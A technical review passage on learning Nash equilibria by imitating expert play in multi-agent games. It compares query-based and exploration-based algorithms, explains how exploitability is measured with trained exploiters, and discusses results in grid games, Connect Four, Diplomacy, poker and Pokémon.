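Tang and colleagues extended DAgger to games with an algorithm called BLADES. In each round, it goes through every possible deviation by each player while the other players follow the current copy, and the expert labels every state that comes up. The learner then fits a new copy, aiming to keep the error small even under the worst deviation. If that worst-case error is ε, the regret gap is of order εuH, where u is the recoverability constant. The recordings do not need to cover any particular states.

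MALICE, the reweighting algorithm from the same paper, never consults the expert, so it still needs recordings that cover every state.

Neither algorithm is practical, because both go through every deviation. In a game with 72 states and four actions, there are 4⁷², or about 2 × 10⁴³, ways to assign one action to each state, and each is a possible deviation. Tang and colleagues described both algorithms as idealised and left practical versions to future work. Their bounds are also stated in terms of the error that remains after training, so they do not give the number of questions the learner must ask the expert.

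### Asking where a best response goes

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues replaced the search through all deviations with a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns a best response to any policy. Their algorithm, MAIL-BRO, repeats three steps:

1. The oracle returns a best response to each player's current copy.
2. Each copy plays against its best response. The learner samples one state from that play and asks the expert for an action there.
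3. The learner shifts the copy's probabilities in that state towards the expert's answer.

At the end, the algorithm returns the copies from a randomly chosen round.

In the three-state game with the simplified payoffs, the copy of player 1 initially plays a₁ in s₃ with probability 0.5, so the oracle sends player 2 to s₃. With a learning rate of 1, the expert's first answer raises this probability to 0.73, the second to 0.82 and the third to 0.87. Player 2 profits from going to s₃ only while the probability is below 0.83, so the oracle stops sending player 2 there after the third answer. The copy still differs from the expert, but player 2 can no longer exploit the difference.

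MAIL-BRO asks the expert on the order of 1/G⁴ questions to reach a Nash gap of G. It reduces the squared distance between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, because a single expert action gives an unbiased estimate of how to reduce it. After K rounds, the average squared distance is at most of order 1/√K. The Nash gap is at most proportional to the square root of that average, so reaching G takes about 1/G⁴ rounds.

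However, the oracle has to know what the opponent wants. A designer who lacks the rewards usually has no way to build one.

### Looking for disagreement

MURMAIL, from the same paper, doesn't need the oracle. It trains an opponent to reach the states where the copy and the expert disagree most. No best response can lead to more disagreement on average than this opponent does, so a copy that is accurate against this opponent is also accurate against a best response.

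Training the opponent is a single-agent reinforcement learning problem in which the reward in each state is the squared distance between the copy and the expert. The learner doesn't know the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate this reward by asking the expert for two independent actions, A and A′, in the same state. The estimate is

1{A = A′} − 2π̂(A | s) + Σₐ π̂(a | s)²,

where the first term is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the expert plays a₁ 60% of the time and the copy plays it half the time. The two answers agree with probability 0.52, so the estimate averages 0.52 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.02. The true squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1², which is also 0.02.

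The method needs many more questions because the learner must train a new opponent every time the copy changes. Reaching an acceptable Nash gap of G takes about 1/G⁴ rounds, and training the opponent in each round takes about 1/G⁴ questions, so the total is of order 1/G⁸. Halving G therefore multiplies the number of questions by 256.

Freihaut and colleagues also ran MURMAIL on the simplified zero-sum game in which cloning fails if the experts never visit the vulnerable state. MURMAIL reduced exploitability even without those visits, but when the experts did visit the state, cloning could reach the same exploitability with less data.

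### Exploring before imitating

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues avoided the repeated training by letting the expert play the game itself. What the other player can reach then no longer depends on the copy, so the learner only has to explore once. Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, works as follows:

1. The expert plays for player 2. For each state s and step h, the learner invents a reward for player 1 that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise.
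2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm practises as player 1 on each invented reward for a fixed number of episodes. The learner keeps every policy that this practice produces.
3. The learner plays N new episodes. In each one, player 1 uses a randomly chosen policy from this collection, and the learner records what expert player 2 does.
4. The learner repeats steps 1 to 3 with the roles swapped, so that the expert plays for player 1 and player 2 explores.
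5. Behavioural cloning fits each player's copy to the actions that player's expert took while the other player explored.

The invented rewards are unrelated to the real ones and only train the explorer to reach particular states. In the three-state game, the target "s₃ at the second step" trains player 2 to play b₂, and the recordings then show expert player 1 responding with a₁.

Freihaut and colleagues proved that N of order H⁶S³A³/G² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on the 1/G² scaling in general. Matching pennies has only one state, so choosing where to ask the expert gives the learner no advantage there.

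The other factors are probably too large. The proof bounds a ratio for state-action pairs by 2SAH, but a copy's error depends only on the state, so a bound of 2SH is enough. Inserting each state's error directly into the sum, as in the section on coverage, then reduces the requirement to order H⁵S²A/G².

The published count also leaves out the expert's actions during practice in step 2. By the theorem's figures, practice takes on the order of S⁴A²H⁸/G expert actions, and the recorded episodes take S³A³H⁷/G². The practice term grows more slowly as G shrinks, so the total still grows as 1/G². But practice takes more expert actions than the recorded episodes until G falls below about A/(SH), which is 0.006 for 72 states, four actions and 10 steps.

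With more than two players, each player explores in turn while experts play for all the others. The requirement grows with the fourth power of the number of players instead of exponentially.

### Games with too many states to visit

MAIL-WARM needs a separate target for every state and step, which is impossible in a game like Connect Four, with more than 4 × 10¹² positions. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, replaces these targets with a single measure of novelty based on features.

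As in the analysis of plain cloning, d known features φ(s, a) describe each state and action. The learner keeps a matrix Λ, the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the explorer's past moves. The explorer's reward for a move is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is large when the move's features differ from those of earlier moves. For example, after 99 moves with features (1, 0), another such move gets a reward of 0.1, but a move with features (0, 1) gets a reward of 1. The explorer plans ahead to collect as much of this reward as it can. The expert controls the other player throughout, and these episodes become the data for cloning.

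The number of episodes is of order H⁶d⁴/G², up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the weights, and does not depend on the number of states. This guarantee holds even when the feature-level concentrability coefficient is infinite, but the features must still satisfy the linearity assumption and be able to express the expert's policy.

The table compares the methods, leaving out logarithms and, in the last row, the factor for the size of the weights.

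| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of G | Effect of halving G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Recordings with finite C_max | H⁴SA·C_max²/G² episodes | × 4 |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state; a pass through all deviations | No count given | – |
| BLADES | Queryable expert; a pass through all deviations | No count given | – |
| MAIL-BRO | Queryable expert; best-response oracle | H⁴SA²/G⁴ answers | × 16 |
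| MURMAIL | Queryable expert | H¹²S⁴A⁵/G⁸ answers | × 256 |
| MAIL-WARM | Queryable expert | H⁶S³A³/G² episodes, plus practice | × 4 |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Queryable expert; suitable features | H⁶d⁴/G² episodes | × 4 |

Viano and colleagues built a neural-network version, DQN-Explore-BC, for games where nobody knows good features. One network learns to predict the explorer's future novelty rewards, and its internal layers supply the features for measuring novelty. As these features change during training, the algorithm recalculates the novelty of all the data it has collected. A separate network then clones the expert's actions. This version has no theoretical guarantee.

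### Experiments on a small grid

Freihaut and colleagues compared plain cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM in a game played on a 3×3 grid. Two players move one square at a time and cannot share a square, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 states. The first to reach a goal in the top right corner wins 1 from the other. They start at equal distances from the goal, so the value of the game is 0. The experts were equilibrium policies computed from the true rewards, and the game is small enough to calculate each copy's exploitability exactly.

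In one version of the experiment, the experts played a single deterministic equilibrium, so every recording contained the same short game and covered only a handful of the 72 states. In the other, they mixed several equilibria and covered more states. The Nash gap of the cloned policies was lower in the second version, but it did not shrink in either version as the data grew. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer expert queries.

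This experiment tested modified versions of the algorithms in the theorems. MAIL-WARM used Q-learning, a simpler reinforcement learning method, with only 100 iterations per target, and MURMAIL averaged its updates in batches to speed it up. The query counts also appear to include only the states sampled from the finished dataset, which would leave out the expert's play during MAIL-WARM's practice. However, many targets were unreachable when the expert played for the other side, so a real game may need much less exploration than the bound suggests.

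Viano and colleagues used the same grid to test features. They tried three kinds:

- A separate feature for each of the 288 pairs of a state and an action.
- 80 features for relations such as the direction of the opponent and whether the goal is adjacent.
- The features learned by a small network with 262 parameters.

Plain cloning fitted the recordings perfectly in all three cases, but only the network's Nash gap went to zero. Viano and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's feature-level coefficient is small, which the theory does not support. They regard the coefficient for separate features as infinite, which means that a best response can reach states missing from the experts' play. As the section on coverage showed, any features that satisfy the linearity assumption then have an infinite coefficient too. More likely, the network happened to choose good actions in the missing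 states.

LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC removed the Nash gap with both the separate and the relational features, but faster with the relational ones. The theory predicts this, because its bound grows with d⁴, where d is the number of features, and is therefore 168 times smaller for the 80 relational features than for the 288 separate ones.

### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four

The larger experiments used perfect solvers as the experts. Tic-Tac-Toe is still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and there DQN-Explore-BC removed the Nash gap while cloning with a neural network did not.

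Calculating a best response in Connect Four takes too much computation, so Viano and colleagues built an opponent that approximates one using the solver's evaluation of each position. While this opponent is losing, it plays random inferior moves to steer the game into positions missing from the copy's training data, avoiding any move that would let the copy win immediately. Once a mistake by the copy gives it a winning position, it plays perfectly. Five other opponents choose moves at random but favour those the solver rates highly, each with more noise than the last. The copy always moves first.

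| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Plain cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so an exact copy of the solver would score 100% in every row. The cloned policy won only about half its games against the noisiest solver, whose moves were close to random (their entropy was 1.69, compared with 1.95 for completely random moves). Asking the expert helped a great deal, but the resulting copy still failed to win 79% of its games against the approximate best response.

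Viano and colleagues also tested whether a simpler explorer would work. On a 5×5 grid, an explorer that moved at random did slightly better than theirs. They also tested a chain game in which the opponent can exploit the copy only after playing one particular sequence of moves, which random play finds about once in 128 attempts. Random exploration struggled there, while DQN-Explore-BC reduced exploitability to zero. Random deviations may therefore be enough for short games with few choices.

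### When asking is worth the cost

A designer with good recordings may not need to query the expert. MAIL-WARM ends by cloning a dataset whose coefficient is at most 2SAH, so plain cloning has the better bound whenever C_max is smaller than that. With 72 states, four actions and 10 steps, the threshold is 5,760. Recordings can under-represent some states by a factor of thousands before exploration has the better bound. If the recordings miss a reachable state completely, C_max is infinite and only exploration has a guarantee.

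The designer usually cannot tell which case applies. Viano and colleagues tried and failed to estimate the feature-level coefficient in advance, and they suspect this is hard even with a best-response oracle. One compromise is to start with the recordings and ask the expert only about situations they don't cover. Freihaut and colleagues describe a version of MURMAIL that starts from cloned policies, so that its opponent searches mainly for states outside the existing data. Nobody has yet designed a method for determining from the recordings how many more questions the expert needs to answer.

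The algorithms also differ in what the expert has to do. In BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, the expert only has to name an action, but often in states that the copy reached by blundering. The expert would never reach some of these in its own play. In MAIL-WARM and LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, the expert plays whole games, so it only meets states that its own play allows, but it must play a great many games against an opponent whose moves make little sense. The Connect Four learner went through 30,000 rounds of exploration, each with at least one game against the solver. A computer program can do this easily, but it would be hard to ask of a person. Exploration also requires someone to carry out the deviations, which is dangerous on a public road, unlike in a board game.

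Finally, all these guarantees assume that the experts are at a Nash equilibrium, which includes how they respond when someone deviates. Suppose a human player 1 always does well in familiar situations but would choose between a₁ and a₂ at random in s₃. However often the learner asks about s₃, the copy will learn the same random choice and lose 0.4 there. Asking the experts reduces only the error from copying, not the experts' own weaknesses. The experts in all of these experiments were solvers or computed equilibria, whereas people may well play worst in the unfamiliar situations that exploration creates.

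## Measuring exploitability in games too large to solve

In games the size of Connect Four or larger, researchers train an opponent to approximate the best response to a copied policy. The test has three steps:

1. Freeze the copy so that it stops learning, and put it in every seat but one.
2. Train a policy for the remaining seat by reinforcement learning, with that player's score as the reward. Because the copies are frozen, any single-agent algorithm will do.
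3. Play new games with the trained policy, and subtract what another copy would have earned in that seat.

The trained policy is called an exploiter, and the difference estimates how much a player can gain by deviating. The test requires the rewards but not the expert.

### Why the result is a lower bound

No exploiter can earn more on average than a true best response, so the exploiter's average gain is a lower bound on the best response's gain. The test does not measure the difference between the two.

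That part can be large. Suppose an opponent gains nothing against the copy unless it makes one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, which beats it. An exploiter that explores at random has about a 5% chance of finding that sequence in 50,000 episodes. Otherwise its score stays flat throughout training, as it would against a copy with no weakness. A successful attack is much more informative. If an exploiter wins 90% of 1,000 new games, the weakness is real, and the sampling error is only about one percentage point.

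Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, train three separate best responses so that their measurement doesn't depend on a single training run succeeding. They study populations of up to 10,000 agents and fix the policy of every agent except the one being trained. Two of the best responses come from standard reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO. The third looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Each trains for 50,000 episodes, and they use the one with the highest average return over 1,000 test episodes.

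PPO and the one-step method each found at least 94% of the gain that REINFORCE found. This agreement makes it less likely that a training run failed, but all three could still miss the sequence of 20 choices, and Li and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. They also divide the gain by r_max·H/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step, which counts the horizon twice. The largest possible gain over H steps is 2·r_max·H, so with γ = 0.99 the result could never exceed 0.02, however exploitable the policy. The values they report for their own method, below 0.02 in two games and below 0.05 in another, are therefore hard to interpret. None of the ten methods they tested is plain behavioural cloning, because all ten also learn from the rewards in the recordings.

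A failed attack is better evidence that a policy is hard to exploit if the same attacker has succeeded against a policy known to be weak. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes exploiters trained against frozen versions of Solly, an agent that learned a small three-player form of Liar's Poker by playing against itself. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version from early in training and about 0.25 against more advanced ones. Their success against the early version shows that they can find weaknesses, so their lower earnings against the advanced versions are a more credible sign that Solly became harder to exploit.

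In Zihan Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, PPO exploiters beat all six policies they trained against in the fighting game Street Fighter. They won between 88% and 100% of the time in matches where both players control the same character and 50% would be break-even. The policies from the method with the highest skill rating lost 94% of the time. All six policies were trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, one against the game's built-in opponent and five against other learning agents. A policy can therefore be highly exploitable without being trained by imitation, so an exploiter's victory over a clone does not by itself show that cloning caused the weakness.

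### Policies cloned from Diplomacy games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They choose their moves secretly and reveal them simultaneously, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk to each other. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a network by behavioural cloning on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. They call this network the blueprint. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

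Gray and colleagues trained an exploiter against six copies of the blueprint, starting it from the blueprint's network. They also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. The copies randomised to the same degree in both tests.

| Player facing six copies of the blueprint | Average score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A seventh copy | 14.3% | 0 |
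| Expert human, over 35 games | 22.5% | 8 |
| Trained exploiter | At least 54% | 40 |

An estimate based on the human games alone would have put the gain at 8 points instead of 40. Gray and colleagues built a stronger agent, SearchBot, by adding search to the blueprint. On each turn, SearchBot calculates an approximate equilibrium for that turn, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. The same experts scored only 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot, and Gray and colleagues concluded that expert humans cannot exploit it. But these experts had also missed most of the blueprint's weakness, so their low score against SearchBot is weak evidence of how much a trained exploiter could gain.

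SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, so it was too slow to train an exploiter against. Gray and colleagues instead recorded SearchBot playing against itself, cloned a fast network from the recordings, and trained an exploiter against the clone. The exploiter scored at least 42%, a gain of 28 points. The researchers expect SearchBot itself to be much less exploitable, which would mean that copying introduced part of the weakness. The size of that part is unknown without a measurement of SearchBot's own exploitability.

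The same problem applies to the blueprint, because the people it imitates were not playing a known equilibrium and may have been just as exploitable. The experiments therefore give a lower bound on the Nash gap of both clones but leave the regret gap unknown.

### Copies, exploiters and unfamiliar partners

Researchers often report a policy's score among copies of itself alongside its scores against exploiters and unfamiliar players. These scores measure different things. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested the blueprint with unfamiliar players by filling all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents. Some were clones of human play, and others used search. Together with the earlier experiment, this gives three scores for the same policy:

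| Other players in the game | The blueprint's average score |
|---|---|
| Six more copies | 14.3% |
| Five more copies and a trained exploiter | At most 7.7% |
| A random mixture from the pool | About 5% |

Any policy, good or bad, would average 14.3% among copies of itself because the scores always add up to 100%, so that test cannot reveal a weakness in a game like this.

The blueprint did worst in the mixed pool, which contained much stronger agents that could win without adapting to it. Its low score there therefore does not make the pool a stricter test of exploitability. Adapting to one opponent can also help little against others. BRBot, which Gray and colleagues built to pick its best reply to the blueprint each turn, averaged 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, which played with less randomness than in the exploiter test. In the mixed pool, BRBot averaged only 16.1%.

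In cooperative games, unfamiliar partners are often the main concern. An exploiter that shares the copy's reward gains nothing by making it fail, so testing with one may not reveal that the copy depends on its usual partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners. Other agents trained with a clone of human play, which they used as a partner and did not try to exploit, and these agents did better with people.

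### Language models and Pokémon battles

Poker solvers are programs that calculate approximate equilibrium play. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on 110,000 decisions based on solver play. In test situations, the final version matched the solver's action and bet size 78% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4. It also beat an earlier version of itself by 25 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the minimum bet, and winning 4 per 100 hands is very good.) But it lost a 1,000-hand match to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands.

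GPT-4 often made "donk bets", which are bets into a player who had raised before the first shared cards appeared. Solvers rarely make these bets because they usually lose money against a good reply, so the training data contained few examples of how to respond. GPT-4 won all 15 hands in which it made one. The move plays the same role as b₂ in the three-state game.

However, Zhuang and colleagues also found that the copy was generally too passive and folded too often, which are errors in familiar situations. The match was too short to show how much each problem contributed. GPT-4 had not trained against the copy, so an opponent trained to exploit it could probably have won more.

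The 78% accuracy can also hide errors in how the copy randomises. The benchmark uses situations where the solver chooses one action more than half the time, and it counts only that action as correct. If the solver bets 60% of the time, a copy that always bets gets a perfect score, even though its L1 error is 0.8.

Beating a single fixed opponent is weak evidence of robustness. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on 320,000 decisions from professional poker hands. The model, with a hand-written fix for all-in play, beat the poker program Slumbot. Slumbot was not trained to exploit the model, so this result gives no upper bound on how much an exploiter could win.

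Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *VGC-Bench*, a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles that includes tools for measuring exploitability. They collected more than 330,000 human games, cloned the play of people above a minimum rating, and used the clone as a starting point for some of their reinforcement learning agents. One of their agents beat a professional when it had to master only one team of Pokémon, but even the method that worked best with one team struggled as the number of teams grew. The win does not show that the agent is hard to exploit, since expert humans in Diplomacy missed most of what a trained exploiter found.

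### Exploitable or merely weak?

An exploiter might beat a copy simply because the copy plays badly in general. This is plausible for clones of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that such clones are weaker than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. According to Jacob and colleagues, a chess network trained on players rated 1900–1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. One likely reason is that strong players plan several moves ahead, while the network picks a move without searching.

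Jacob and colleagues improved such clones with a search that stays close to human play. In Diplomacy, their agent maximises its expected score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the cloned policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. In chess and Go, some versions won more than 90% of their games against the original clone while predicting human moves better than it did. The clones were already weak in ordinary play, so these opponents did not need to steer them into positions that people would avoid.

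BRBot's results are also consistent with the blueprint being weak in general. BRBot adapts specifically to the blueprint, but it did almost as well against six copies of DipNet, an earlier network cloned from human games (67.3%, compared with 69.3% against the blueprint). Either both networks are weak in general, or they share specific weaknesses because they learned from overlapping data.

Three comparisons would help to separate general weakness from missing off-path data:

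- **Use an equally strong opponent that has not trained against the copy.** If it scores as much as the exploiter, general weakness is enough to explain the loss. If the exploiter scores much more, the copy has specific weaknesses, but these could still be habits in familiar situations, such as showing heads too often in matching pennies.
- **Restrict the exploiter to moves that are common in the recordings.** Any gain that remains does not depend on unusual moves. If most of the gain disappears, missing data is the more likely explanation.
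- **Add expert data from the states the exploiter visited.** Train one copy with these additions and another with the same amount of extra ordinary play, then train a new exploiter against each. If missing data caused the loss, the first copy should be much harder to exploit. Reusing the old exploiter would show only whether the known weaknesses had gone.

The last comparison requires an expert who can play from unusual positions. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a Pokémon system that generates such positions for its own training. The system starts from a policy cloned from human replays and improves through self-play with search. A fixed number of times per battle, it copies the current position, changes details such as a Pokémon's health, and plays the altered battle to the end. But the system's own search chooses the moves, so they do not show what the human players would have done.

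Most of the evidence that missing data causes exploitability comes from small games, such as the three-state game, the 72-state grid and Tic-Tac-Toe. The experts in those games played equilibrium strategies, so the copies cannot have inherited weaknesses from them. In the much larger game of Connect Four, Viano and colleagues used only an approximate best response. The Diplomacy experiments show that two cloned networks were highly exploitable in a large game, but they do not show whether missing data or weak play was the cause.
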